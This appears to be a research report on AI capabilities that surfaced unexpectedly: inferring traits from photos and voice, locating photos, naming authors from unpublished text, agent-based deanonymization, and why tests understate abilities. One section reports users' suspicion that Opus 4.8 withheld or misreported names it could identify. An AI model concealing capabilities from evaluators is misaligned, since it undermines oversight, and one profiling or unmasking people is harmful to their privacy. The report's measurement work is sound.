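Tömekçe and colleagues also found that the models' ranking at inferring traits from the photos closely matched their ranking on a general test of visual understanding and reasoning. They tested only seven models, and there was an exception on one task, where Google's Gemini-Pro beat GPT-4V at naming where a photo was taken. But the finding agrees with the Llama 2 results and fits the idea that trait inference is a by-product of general skill. If it is, developers who improve a model's understanding of pictures will probably also make it better at profiling people, even if they don't intend to.

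### Later measurements, 2025 and 2026

#### Several photos at once

In *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 251 volunteers to provide ten photos each and report 12 of their own traits, including health, income and personality type. Given all ten photos and a single prompt, four leading models scored between 76% and 80% when inferring these traits. With only five photos, the best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, dropped from 80% to 62%. An album can therefore reveal a lot about a person even if no single photo does.

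The researchers then built a system in which one model describes the photos individually and in groups of three, and another combines the descriptions and asks follow-up questions. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the system scored 90.5%. Fifty educated people who could use search engines scored 75.5% on a sample of the same albums, about the same as the models scored with a single prompt.

Linking photos to a person is a related skill. In *MultiPriv*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 50 vision-language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on tasks such as deciding whether two images belong to the same person and matching a trait to a name. They report that 60% of widely used models can do this kind of reasoning, with accuracy of up to 80%. The study used 40 synthetic people and deliberately included the connecting clues, so the results are better evidence of the models' reasoning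 than of their success with real albums.

#### Voice

Results for voice are less consistent. *HearSay Benchmark* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models that accept audio on 22,064 clips of real speakers. The nine open models identified gender 93% of the time on average, but their averages on the other seven traits ranged from 15% for education to 43% for health. One model scored 61% on income and 8% on social class, which is odd because the two traits are closely related. Refusal rates also varied widely by trait. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 61% of questions about income and under 2% of those about gender.

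*The Man Behind the Sound* (2025) reports a much higher figure, an average of 81% across 12 traits for one pair of models working together. But its material includes clips from television dramas, where writers and actors deliberately signal a character's age, class and job.

#### Personality

Personality remains hard to infer. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which GPT models estimated the five standard personality traits from people's writing. The estimates correlated with the writers' own test scores at roughly 0.25 to 0.40, a modest result that is about as good as that of the trained predictors of the 2010s. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025) calls the problem unresolved. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) notes that existing evaluations had relied largely on synthetic texts or on labels from crowd workers.

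#### Assistants that give their users away

*InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested the most recent models for a different risk, that an AI assistant's replies could reveal sensitive facts about its user. Each assistant was given a memory of an invented user, including records that pointed to something sensitive, such as diabetes, a religion or money trouble. It answered routine messages on the user's behalf, for instance about a hotel booking. A second model then read only the message and the reply, and tried to guess the sensitive fact.

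When told to protect privacy, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, Anthropic's Sonnet-5.5 and Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash named the secret outright less than 1% of the time, but the second model still inferred it from their replies in 25%, 16% and 16% of cases, respectively. For example, an assistant's request for a fridge for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast strongly suggests that its user has diabetes. The researchers estimated the rate of lucky guesses from replies written without the sensitive records and excluded them from these figures. However, they counted a case as a leak if any one of five replies gave the secret away within three guesses, so the rate for a single reply is probably lower.

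### What the accuracy figures measure

The two Reddit studies measured accuracy as agreement with a researcher's guess, which was based on much the same evidence the model saw. Tömekçe and colleagues checked their photo labels against the poster's last 100 comments, but a label could be kept just because the comments didn't contradict it. If the researcher and the model both assume that a pink bedroom belongs to a woman, the model's answer counts as correct even if the bedroom is a man's. This matters most for the 94.5% accuracy on sex, since few of the photos showed a person. When Staab and colleagues had a second person relabel about a quarter of their data, the two labellers agreed on 222 of the 246 labels they were both confident about. Careless labelling is therefore unlikely to be a problem, but the labellers may have agreed because they shared a stereotype.

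The text results have some firmer support. Staab and colleagues also gave GPT-4 tweets from a 2018 competition whose organisers had recorded each author's sex. GPT-4 identified the sex of 90.2% of authors correctly. The best competition entry, a model trained for the task, had scored 82.2%, although on a different sample.

The figures also cover only the traits that a person could guess. The 1,066 labels average about two of the eight traits per Reddit profile. The researchers had no confident label for the other six, so a model could invent answers for those without losing points. On the photos, models lost points for declining to guess. Gemini-Pro scored only 52% on sex, largely because it often answered that nobody could tell from a picture with no person in it. Tömekçe and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited capabilities, but it was arguably the best answer for many of those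 photos.

Self-reported labels avoid some of these problems but introduce others. In the study by Liu and colleagues, volunteers chose photos that hinted at their traits, and some replaced their own photos with similar pictures from the web. The scoring gave partial credit for near misses, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the top performer, also judged how close the answers were for several traits.

People disagree about what an image reveals. In *Rethinking Visual Privacy*, Tsaprazlis, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked people and models which private attributes could be inferred from 65 images. Agreement was above 90% for objective attributes such as medical information, but only 55% to 68% for subjective ones such as race, emotional state and lifestyle. Evaluations of subjective attributes may therefore have no agreed answer to score a model against. Models tended to find more private information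 than people did, except about race, where they found less.

An average can also hide unequal accuracy. If 80% of a forum's members are men, and a model classifies 95% of the men and 60% of the women correctly, its overall accuracy is 88%, but it is wrong about 40% of the women. Liu and colleagues found that models too often placed people in higher social classes, so those errors affect people with less money. *AudioTrust* (2025) describes models inferring a speaker's likely ethnicity from their accent, an inference that will be wrong for people who grew up somewhere their ancestors did not.

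A user who asks a model about one person gets an answer and usually a plausible explanation, but no accuracy figure. The explanation can be just as fluent when the answer is wrong, and an employer or a jealous partner may act on that answer anyway. Errors don't reliably protect the person's identity either. *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective* (2026) found that speaker profiles built by trained classifiers still posed a privacy risk even though some of the inferred traits were wrong.

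### A predictor nobody built

Predicting a trait from Likes or faces used to require labelled data, some statistics and a new model fitted for each trait. With a general model, someone needs only the target's posts or photos and a question in ordinary language. They can ask about a trait that no researcher has studied, and the model will probably give some answer.

This convenience doesn't necessarily mean lower accuracy. Besides the result on tweets, Liu and colleagues found that a general model with a simple prompt estimated age correctly from the volunteers' photos 70% of the time, against 56% for a specialised age-estimation model. The comparison favours the general model, because the specialised one relies on faces and most of the photos had none. But being able to use other clues, such as a bookshelf or a kitchen, is also an advantage in practice.

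A general model can predict age, income, health and many other traits, even though its developer never decided to build those predictors. Its error rates are unknown unless someone measures them, whereas the makers of a purpose-built predictor chose its trait and measured its errors. An early study of GPT-4 had mentioned this kind of inference as a potential threat, but Staab and colleagues knew of no earlier work that had measured it. They shared their data with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google before publishing, so the developers received outside evidence of how well models already on the market could profile people.

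Training hosted models to refuse to infer personal traits would not stop downloadable models from doing so. An open model running in the multi-step system of Liu and colleagues scored 78.5%, close to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score with a single prompt. Removing the ability would also harm useful ones, because describing a picture or explaining slang draws on many of the same cues as working out who posted it.

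## Two capabilities that users found: locating photos and naming authors

The researchers who first studied private-attribute inference suspected a problem and built a test for it. Two related abilities became widely known after users came across them. In April 2025, people playing with a new OpenAI model found that it could often tell where they had taken a photo. In April 2026, a journalist found that a new Anthropic model could name her as the author of paragraphs she had never published.

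### Where a photo was taken

OpenAI released o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, on 16 April 2025. The next day, the news site TechCrunch reported that users were giving it restaurant menus, street scenes and selfies and asking it to name the place. Many treated it like GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess where a street photograph was taken. Within about two weeks, the blogger Scott Alexander had tried o3 on his own photos. It placed a picture of bare rocks in the right part of Nepal but got the location of his old house wrong.

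o3 added the ability to crop, enlarge and rotate an image, and to search the web, while it reasoned. A model that looks at a whole street at once may fail to read the lettering on a distant bus. If it can crop the image to the bus, enlarge it and look up the company's name, it may be able to identify the town.

Much of the ability was older, though. TechCrunch gave some of the same photos to GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model that could not manipulate images in this way. More often than not, it reached the same correct answer as o3, and faster. One exception was a photo of a dim bar with a purple rhinoceros head on the wall. GPT-4o guessed that it was a British pub, while o3 correctly placed it in Brooklyn.

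OpenAI had known about part of this for 19 months. When it released GPT-4V in September 2023, it published a *system card*, a document in which a developer reports the tests it ran on a model before release. OpenAI had tested whether GPT-4V could identify the city where a photo was taken. It warned that someone could use this skill to find people who did not want to be found, but added that the model could rarely narrow a location further than the city. In 2024, Tömekçe and colleagues tested the skill independently and found that GPT-4V's answers became more precise when it could enlarge parts of the photo, as o3 later could.

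The o3 system card covered requests to identify people in pictures but, as TechCrunch pointed out, did not address working out where a picture was taken. OpenAI told TechCrunch that visual reasoning was useful for accessibility, research and emergency response. It said it had trained its models to refuse requests for private information, had added safeguards against identifying private individuals in images, and monitored for abuse. These measures mostly concern identifying people, so they do little to stop a stalker who already knows someone's name from finding their home using a photo of the view from their balcony.

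Before the end of the month, Weidi Luo and colleagues tested o3 on 50 photos of people in everyday surroundings, and it located 60% of the photos to within a mile. Fifty photos chosen by hand are too few for a reliable figure, but the result was much more precise than the city-level limit that OpenAI had described for GPT-4V.

So the ability to locate photos was only partly "unanticipated". OpenAI had thought of the skill, tested a coarse version of it and published a reassuring limit, which a later model exceeded. In April 2025, people were surprised mainly by how precise and easy it had become.

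### A journalist's unpublished drafts

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026, a year to the day after o3. Kelsey Piper, a journalist who has written online for her whole adult life, tests each new model from the large developers. In one test, she pastes in something she has never published and asks who wrote it. She describes how Opus 4.7 did in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, published in The Argument.

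Her first sample was 125 words from a draft column about watching another country's political television. Opus 4.7 answered that the likeliest author was Kelsey Piper. She then tried texts further from her usual work, and put most of them to OpenAI's and Google's chatbots as well:

| Unpublished text | Opus 4.7 | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political column, 125 words | Piper | Matthew Yglesias | Scott Alexander |
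| School progress report on a pupil's writing | Piper | Freddie deBoer | Duncan Sabien |
| Film review | Piper | Piper | Ursula Vernon |
| Fantasy novel, about 500 words | Piper | K. J. Parker | not given |
| College application essay, 15 years old | Piper | Piper | not given |

Several of the wrong answers were close, since Yglesias, Alexander and deBoer write online essays for much the same readers as Piper. ChatGPT was right twice, so the skill was not unique to Claude. Claude seems to have become this good at it only recently, since Opus 4.6, released in February, had attributed the film review to Elizabeth Sandifer just the week before.

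Claude does not appear to have identified Piper from her account. She had switched off the memory feature, kept no personal details in her settings and used incognito mode. A friend got the same result on his own computer, as did Piper when she sent the text through the programming interface, which bypasses the chat product. She also told the model not to search the web.

These controls do well at ruling out account information as the source of Claude's answers, but they do less to rule out clues in the texts themselves. The political column narrows the candidates to political columnists, and the application essay describes competitive debating, which Piper thinks may have helped. She also had to press Claude harder on the essay because it at first declined to identify a student.

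The models' explanations did not help show how they had identified Piper. Claude's explanation was that effective altruists, whose movement Piper is associated with, are famously fond of the film she had reviewed, but she doubts that they are. ChatGPT's was that the application essay was clearly by someone who would grow up to explain complex policy. Piper thinks the models pick up on habits of style and then make up a chain of deductions afterwards.

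#### People who publish little

Piper also tried passages by friends who have little or no writing online under their own names, and Claude could not identify the writers. But when she gave it one friend's messages from a private chat channel, it guessed two other members of the channel, one of them Piper. It attributed another friend's writing to a different friend. People who talk to each other a lot come to write alike, so even a wrong guess can reveal who the writer's friends are.

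#### Was it the guessing game?

A reader of The Argument proposed a different explanation. Piper had played this game with earlier models, and few other people had. If accounts of those games were in Claude's training data, it might have learned that "Kelsey Piper" is a likely answer when someone pastes in an essay and asks who wrote it. The reader pointed to the application essay, which should not sound much like her adult prose, and to the friend's messages, which Claude had wrongly attributed to Piper.

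This objection is reasonable, and Piper's tests cannot rule it out because they did not include a control batch of similar essays by other people. If Claude had named Piper for a good share of those too, her five hits would mean much less.

The replications are evidence that this explanation is incomplete, because Claude also recognised people who were not known for playing the game. One blogger, who calls himself an incredibly minor presence on the internet, wrote two new paragraphs on 17 April about a martial art he had hardly ever mentioned online, and Opus 4.7 reliably named him. Another user got a correct answer from an unpublished story that was in an unfamiliar style and about 40% written by a language model. Claude's top guess for a recent comment by a third user was also correct, although it put the chance that someone else wrote the comment at more than half.

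Not everyone succeeded. One user had four hits and four misses, and thought the hits came from subjects he was known for rather than his style. Claude could identify another writer from most of a blog post but not from shorter extracts. Small changes in the set-up also affected the results. The reader who repeated Piper's own test first got Alexander and Yglesias, then realised that Claude was choosing from a list of favourite writers in his account settings. After he deleted the list, Claude repeatedly named Piper.

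### Did Opus 4.8 lose the skill?

Anthropic released Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026, six weeks after Opus 4.7, and users who repeated their tests got worse results. The minor blogger found that the new model refused far more often and never named him when it did guess. A better-known writer needed four rounds of persuasion to get any guesses, and his name was not among the first twenty. Opus 4.7 had identified him from the same text without refusing.

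Some users suspected that Anthropic had trained the model to hide its ability to identify who had written a text. They understood the possible reason, since an official in an authoritarian country should not be able to paste in a dissident's pamphlet and get a name. But they disliked the idea, because a worrying ability is harder to study when the model hides it. Others thought the ability itself had declined. One user suggested that comparing the finished version of an open model with its raw version, trained only to predict text, might help settle the question. The raw version has not been trained when to refuse, so if it could complete "posted by" with the right name and the finished version could not, the later training would be responsible.

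The evidence on Opus 4.8 itself is thin and mixed. It had earlier identified the better-known writer from 500 words of a forthcoming post, with the most obvious clues removed, so it could still recognise at least him. But refusal training alone does not explain why a model would give wrong names after agreeing to guess. It may have made less effort, withheld names it could have given, or become worse at recognising obscure writers. Users could not tell which by asking it more questions, and one of them suggested that Anthropic should test such abilities when people raise concerns and publish the results.

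### The first large measurement

On 24 November 2026, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) published a systematic study of how well models name authors, *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*. They gave each model a single text and asked for the author's name, the evidence for it and a confidence level. The models had no web access, no list of candidates and no writing samples to compare it with, so they could draw only on what they had learned in training.

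A model may have seen the text in such a test before, with the author's name on it, so Desai and colleagues used two kinds of material. The first was private peer reviews, in which researchers assess each other's papers anonymously. Hal Daumé III, a team member, had been a programme chair of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2020 and still had its 15,136 reviews, by 3,342 people. With approval from his university's ethics board, he ran the tests on those reviews alone, and his colleagues never saw them. Four of the team and two doctoral students contributed another 398 reviews that they had written themselves.

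The second kind was writing that first appeared online after 22 September 2026, the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. It consisted of short stories, research papers, long Reddit comments and signed peer reviews from journals.

The table gives the share of texts for which each model named the right person. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. For papers, naming any co-author counted as correct, and for Reddit the model had to give the exact username.

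| Texts | Number | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews, never published | 15,136 | 55% | 49% | 38% | 22% |
| Other private reviews, by six people | 398 | 56% | 41% | 41% | 9% |
| Papers on language processing | 120 | 46% | 35% | 32% | 23% |
| Stories | 206 | 32% | 20% | 19% | 23% |
| Reddit comments | 1,258 | 31% | 17% | 10% | 5% |
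| Published journal reviews | 1,559 | 21% | 15% | 17% | 13% |

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the only open-weight model in the test, named 5% of the ICML reviewers.

The ICML figure is the most striking, because a random guess among the conference's 3,342 reviewers would be right about once in 3,000 tries. But machine learning researchers are unusually easy to identify because they publish a great deal, much of it online. For the journal reviews, which came from other fields and a wider range of people, the figure was 21%. AI writing partly explains this low figure. Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged about half of the journal reviews as AI-generated, and models named the reviewer for hardly any of those. On the rest, Fable 5.2 was right 39% of the time.

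#### Style, subject or citations

A model might name an author because it knows who works on a topic, without recognising the writing. To check this, the researchers took 34 papers that Pangram judged to be human-written. They gave Opus 5.5 five keywords for each paper and asked it to name two people who worked on the problem. For 12% of the papers, one of the two was an author. With the title and abstract, the figure was 53%. When they gave it the full text and asked who had written it, the figure was 76%. Knowledge of the field therefore explains much of the model's success at naming authors of papers.

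It explains much less for reviews. Opus 5.5 correctly guessed the reviewer 2% of the time when given the title and abstract of the reviewed paper, and 28% of the time when given the review itself.

Reviewers also reveal who they are by citing their own work. Only 106 of the 1,559 journal reviews contained such citations. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer in 80% of those, compared with 17% of the others. Desai and colleagues could not run either check on the ICML reviews because their ethics approval did not cover it. If ICML reviewers cited themselves about as often, self-citation would account for only a few percentage points of the 55%, but nobody has counted, and they may well have cited themselves more often.

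These results don't separate writing style from other clues to a writer's identity. Explanations for correct answers tended to mention technical reasoning and earlier research, while explanations for wrong answers focused on the layout of the review. In one example, Fable 5.2 identified a reviewer from clues that a colleague in his field might also have used: his description of himself as a wellbeing researcher, his position in a specialist debate about growth and happiness, and his British spelling with slightly foreign syntax.

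#### Who the models recognise

Accuracy depended mostly on how much of a person's writing a model had probably seen, as the Reddit results show best. Fable 5.2 correctly identified who wrote 2% of comments by users with no activity in the same forum over the previous year. This rose to 13% for users with up to 50 posts and comments, and to 69% for those with more than 500. The 69% figure, which appears in the paper's abstract, covers 165 of the 1,258 comments. Fable 5.2 identified 26% of the users at least once.

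Success also varied by forum. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 79% of comments in a forum for C++ programmers and 13% in one for questions about anthropology. This may be because developers collect more text from programming forums to improve their models' coding, but that is speculation.

The pattern was the same for stories. Fable 5.2 named the author of all 34 stories by people with more than 10,000 ratings on the book site Goodreads, but of only 4% of stories by people without a profile there. Opus 5.5, Argon and GPT-6.1 Sol identified none of the writers without a profile. This matches Piper's experience with her friends.

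Outsiders cannot search these models' training data to see who is in it, so the researchers gave each model only a name or username and had it rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3. The ratings predicted well whether the model could identify the person from their writing. Fable 5.2 identified none of the ICML reviews by people it rated 0, and 76% of those by people it rated 3. For Reddit users, Opus 5.5's rating separated the accounts it could identify from the rest with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for the amount they had posted. A person can therefore get a rough idea of their exposure by asking a model to rate its familiarity with their name, and a developer could do the same for thousands of names at very little cost.

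More reasoning can help a model identify people who are barely familiar to it, so familiarity does not fully determine the outcome. The researchers tested models on 442 comments from 216 Reddit accounts, varying how long each model reasoned before answering. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed about 90% of the comments by very familiar users at every reasoning setting. Between the lowest and highest settings, its accuracy rose from 8% to 38% for slightly familiar users and from zero to 8% for unfamiliar ones. The slightly familiar group had only 19 accounts, so the size of its gain is uncertain. Even so, a test at the default setting would have understated the model's ability to identify the people least likely to think themselves at risk.

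#### Confident answers

A model that is right about a third of the time can still be useful for unmasking people if its confidence shows which answers are likely to be correct. On the recent public texts, Fable 5.2 put its confidence at 25% or higher for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were correct. They included about four-fifths of all its correct answers, so someone who wanted names could discard the rest and lose little.

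This depends heavily on the model. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reported an average confidence of 43% but was right 5% of the time. A person who trusted it would accuse many innocent people.

#### Refusals and the Opus 4.8 dispute

Desai and colleagues told Anthropic and OpenAI about their results before publishing. At that point the models rarely refused. The two Claude models refused most often, but they declined under 2% of the texts when the researchers used the programming interface.

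The same model behaved very differently elsewhere. The researchers sent 500 Reddit comments to Fable 5.2 both through the interface and through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, with the tools switched off and the same instructions. They also tried two prompts: the detailed one from the main study, and a plain question asking which user had written the comment. With the plain question in Claude Code, the model named the right person for 22 comments. With the detailed prompt through the interface, it did so for 181. That is 4% against 36% from one model on the same comments. (Both figures come from a sample that favoured users the model knew.)

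Anyone who had tried only the first set-up would have concluded that Fable 5.2 could not do the task. Differences in set-up probably explain some of the disagreement among users of Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but they do not settle it. When Fable 5.2 did name someone in Claude Code, it was usually right (22 of 34 people), whereas users of Opus 4.8 complained of wrong names as well as refusals. Desai and colleagues did not test Opus 4.8.

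#### When the skill arrived

They also did not test Opus 4.7 or any older model on naming people. Their study includes 72 models released since July 2024, but only for telling AI writing from human writing. For naming people, they used six models, all released between September and November 2026. Fable 5.2 did best, naming nearly twice as many Reddit users from their comments as Opus 5.5, which was less than two months older. Part of that gap may be because Fable 5.2 reasoned for longer by default.

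Only scattered reports therefore indicate when models became able to name authors. According to the earlier research that Desai and colleagues review, language models in 2025 could identify famous authors but struggled with less popular ones. One well-known online writer says Claude has recognised him since Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Another user tried and failed around the time of Opus 4.1, in 2025, then succeeded with Opus 4.7. Opus 4.6 failed to identify Piper in April 2026, but Opus 4.7 identified her.

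These reports are consistent if models became able to recognise different writers at different times, first novelists with millions of readers, then prominent bloggers, then people with a few hundred comments in a programming forum. The ability that seemed to Piper to appear suddenly in Opus 4.7 may have improved gradually until it was good enough to identify her.

#### Defences

A writer can do little about text that a model has already learned from, since deleting it from the web does not remove it from the model. Rewriting new text with AI helps somewhat. The researchers had Gemini 4 Argon disguise the style of each text while keeping its meaning. Opus 5.5's accuracy then fell from 41% to about 16% on the private reviews, but only from 17% to 10% on Reddit. Among the 34 stories by writers it rated as very familiar, Opus 5.5 named the right writer for 32 before rewriting and still did so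 for 27 or 28 afterward.

The model can also use this knowledge to imitate authors. Desai and colleagues asked Opus 5.5 to write Reddit comments in the style of particular users, giving it only the username and the forum. They then showed the imitations to a fresh copy of the model. For 45% of the users whom the model knew well and had identified from real comments, the copy attributed at least one imitation to the person imitated. It is unknown whether the imitations would fool a human reader.

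### Finding people by searching

A search engine lets a model name people it did not learn about in training. In February 2026, two months before Piper's discovery, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues tested agents, which are models that can carry out a series of steps with tools such as web search, in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*.

They selected 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. Each user's profile linked to their LinkedIn page, so their real identity was known. A model summarised each user's posts into a description of the person and removed names, handles and personal links. An agent then searched the web for someone who matched the description. It correctly identified 226 of the 338 users (67%) and named the wrong person 25 times, so 90% of the names it gave were right. It declined to answer in nearly all the remaining cases. Each attempt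 cost between $1 and $4.

Lermen and colleagues say that their test profiles were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts, since people who link to their LinkedIn page are not trying to hide. They also tried a more realistic case, using interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The agent appeared to identify nine of the 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, but the researchers had no answer key and had to judge the matches themselves.

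For larger collections of accounts, they replaced the agent with a four-stage process. A model *extracts* identifying facts from someone's posts, a program *searches* for profiles with similar descriptions, a model *reasons* about the best candidates, and the system *calibrates* its confidence so that it can give no answer when confidence is low. The structure comes from the 2008 re-identification of Netflix subscribers, but the new process works on ordinary prose instead of requiring tables of film ratings.

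The two studies measure different dangers, so their percentages aren't comparable. The agents worked from a person's whole posting history and looked for facts, such as a job or a home town. Desai and colleagues gave their models one text, in which the author might have revealed nothing personal. The difference matters most for people who publish little. Piper concluded that anyone without much public writing under their real name was safe for the time being. That holds for a model working from memory, but it is too optimistic for someone who has posted for years under a pseudonym and whose employer lists them on its website. An agent can connect the posts to the listing without reading anything written under the person's real name.

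Lermen and colleagues stress that their agents used clues a skilled investigator would also notice. The main change is the cost, as it was with the Reddit profiles that GPT-4 processed for four cents each.

### How long discovery and measurement took

Users found both abilities within about a day of the releases that made them famous, partly because of existing habits. Piper already had a test and ran it on each new model, so she noticed almost as soon as one passed. Guessing where photos were taken was already a popular game. An ability that nobody routinely tried could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

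Researchers were quick to measure how well models locate photos but slower to measure how well they name authors, although the naming experiments were cheap. Desai and colleagues estimate that theirs cost about $2,700, excluding a few runs. Most of the seven-month delay was spent waiting for someone to decide to run the experiments and find texts whose authors were known but not public. If the writer who remembers Opus 4.5 recognising him is right, the delays were longer, as shown in the last row of the table.

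| Capability | Model and release | First public reports | First measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the city in a photo | GPT-4V, September 2023 | At release, by OpenAI | Before release, by OpenAI; 2024, by Tömekçe and colleagues |
| Locating a photo more closely | o3, 16 April 2025 | 17 April 2025 (1 day) | Late April 2025 (under 2 weeks) |
| Naming a writer from one unpublished text | Opus 4.7, 16 April 2026 | By about 17 April 2026 (1 day) | 24 November 2026, by Desai and colleagues, on newer models (7 months) |
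| The same, if Opus 4.5 could already do it | Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | April 2026 (nearly 5 months) | 24 November 2026, on newer models (1 year) |

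## Why a capability can be present and not show up in tests

A test score depends on the tester's prompt, tools and computation as well as on the model. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised far more Reddit users in one of Desai and colleagues' set-ups than in another. Training can also teach a model not to use a capability, and testers will miss a capability if nobody thinks to test for it.

### Step-by-step prompting

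*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, January 2022) showed how much better large models do at word problems if they write out their working. It came out 20 months after OpenAI announced GPT-3.

The researchers began each prompt with a few solved problems and then asked a new one. In one problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. After an example that gave only the final answer, the model answered 27. After an example that included the working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct.

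A language model writes its reply one fragment at a time and can use what it has already written. If it writes out its working, it can reach the final number through a series of small calculations instead of having to produce it in one go. Tests gave little support to two other explanations. Having the model write a row of dots before answering, which gave it extra computation but no reasoning, hardly helped. Having it write the working after the answer hardly helped either.

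In May 2022, Kojima, Gu and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that the examples were not necessary. The team added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model reason, then gave its reasoning back to it and asked for the final answer. The table shows text-davinci-002's scores on two sets of arithmetic word problems.

| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
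|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 17.7% | 10.4% |
| Eight solved examples, answers only | 33.8% | 15.6% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 78.7% | 40.7% |
| Eight solved examples with working | 93.0% | 48.7% |

Someone who had tested this model with the question alone would have concluded that it was bad at arithmetic. However, text-davinci-002 was a later version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions, so we can't tell from the table how well the 2020 original would have done, or exactly how long the skill went unnoticed.

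Kojima and colleagues had chosen this prompt as the best of several wordings they compared. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) then used a program to search for a better one and found a longer version that raised the scores to 82.0% and 43.0%.

The trick doesn't always work, and on one set of common-sense questions it lowered the score from 68.8% to 64.6%. Wei and colleagues found that it helped only models with around 100 billion parameters, because smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical reasoning. A researcher who first tried it on a small, cheap model would probably have dropped it.

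Minor details of a prompt, such as how it requests the final answer, can also change a score. Kojima and colleagues tested the same model on yes-or-no questions, where guessing would be right about half the time. It scored 12.7% with one phrasing of the request and 54.3% with another. A score so far below chance suggests that the model often didn't give a usable yes or no, so the lower score is a poor measure of what the model knew.

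### Tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning

People also improve models by connecting them to tools, such as web browsers, or by *fine-tuning* them (training them a little further, often on examples of one kind of task). Another way is to run a model inside a *scaffold*, a program that splits a job into parts, stores notes and feeds results back to the model.

These improvements help with different tasks, so their benefits are hard to compare. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common unit, the *compute-equivalent gain*, which is the increase in training computation that would have had the same effect as the improvement.

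Suppose a developer trains a model with an amount of computation *C* and then improves it with some technique. Let *C′* be the computation needed to train a model that performs equally well without the technique. Then

compute-equivalent gain = *C′* / *C*

For example, Google trained versions of its language model PaLM with 62 billion and 540 billion parameters on the same amount of text, so the larger version took about nine times as much computation to train. Putting a few worked examples with step-by-step reasoning in the prompt improved the smaller version's GSM8K score by more than moving to the larger version did.

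Davidson and colleagues worked out similar figures for other techniques:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning GPT-3 to use a web browser | About 13 on answering questions | 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts and maths, none on translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
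| Step-by-step prompting | About 9 on several tests | None | Up to 10 times |
| Generating 100 solutions and having a second model pick the best | Over 26 on maths | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning GPT-3 to follow instructions | Over 3,900 on following instructions, none on many other tasks | 0.31% | Unchanged |

Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, meaning that they improved the model as much as increasing its training computation more than fivefold would. If users can apply one of these techniques and the developer tested only the plain model, the developer has in effect tested a model with less than a fifth of the training computation of the one available to users. Far more people can apply these techniques than can train a large model. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the computation for training GPT-4 cost about $50 million, so a technique that costs 0.01% as much would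 cost $5,000.

These estimates are rough. The researchers took the figures from other people's papers, and papers that introduce a technique tend to report the tasks on which it works. A gain of 20 on maths doesn't imply a gain of 20 in general. Step-by-step prompting also gave smaller gains on the newer models they checked. The unit doesn't apply to tasks that a model cannot attempt without the scaffold, such as operating laboratory equipment.

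Fine-tuning also complicates comparisons between models. According to research reviewed in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), training after the main run often brings out latent abilities, so models trained with similar amounts of computation can differ widely in what they do.

### Computation for each task

A tester must also limit how long a model can work on a problem, usually by capping the number of *tokens* (words and word fragments) it reads and writes. Many published tests set a modest cap, so a model may fail a problem because it ran out of tokens.

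McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues measured how much this matters in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). Most of the team works at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. On most of their tests, they gave six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, far more inference compute than usual. They had each model summarise its earlier work when its context window was nearly full, and let it submit answers repeatedly. The table shows the average gains across the six models, in percentage points.

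| Test | Typical limit (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

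The software gains may be small because the usual limits were already generous. That doesn't explain HealthBench, where scores barely changed even though the limit rose more than 600-fold. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the researchers used only 12 problems and the gain varied greatly between models.

The institute also had results for ten models on 71 hacking exercises. All ten were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, so the tests established only a minimum for what each model could do.

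Newer models generally made better use of a large budget. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models' scores levelled off early as the budget grew, while later models' scores mostly kept improving. A budget limit that was adequate for one generation can therefore hide more of what the next one can do.

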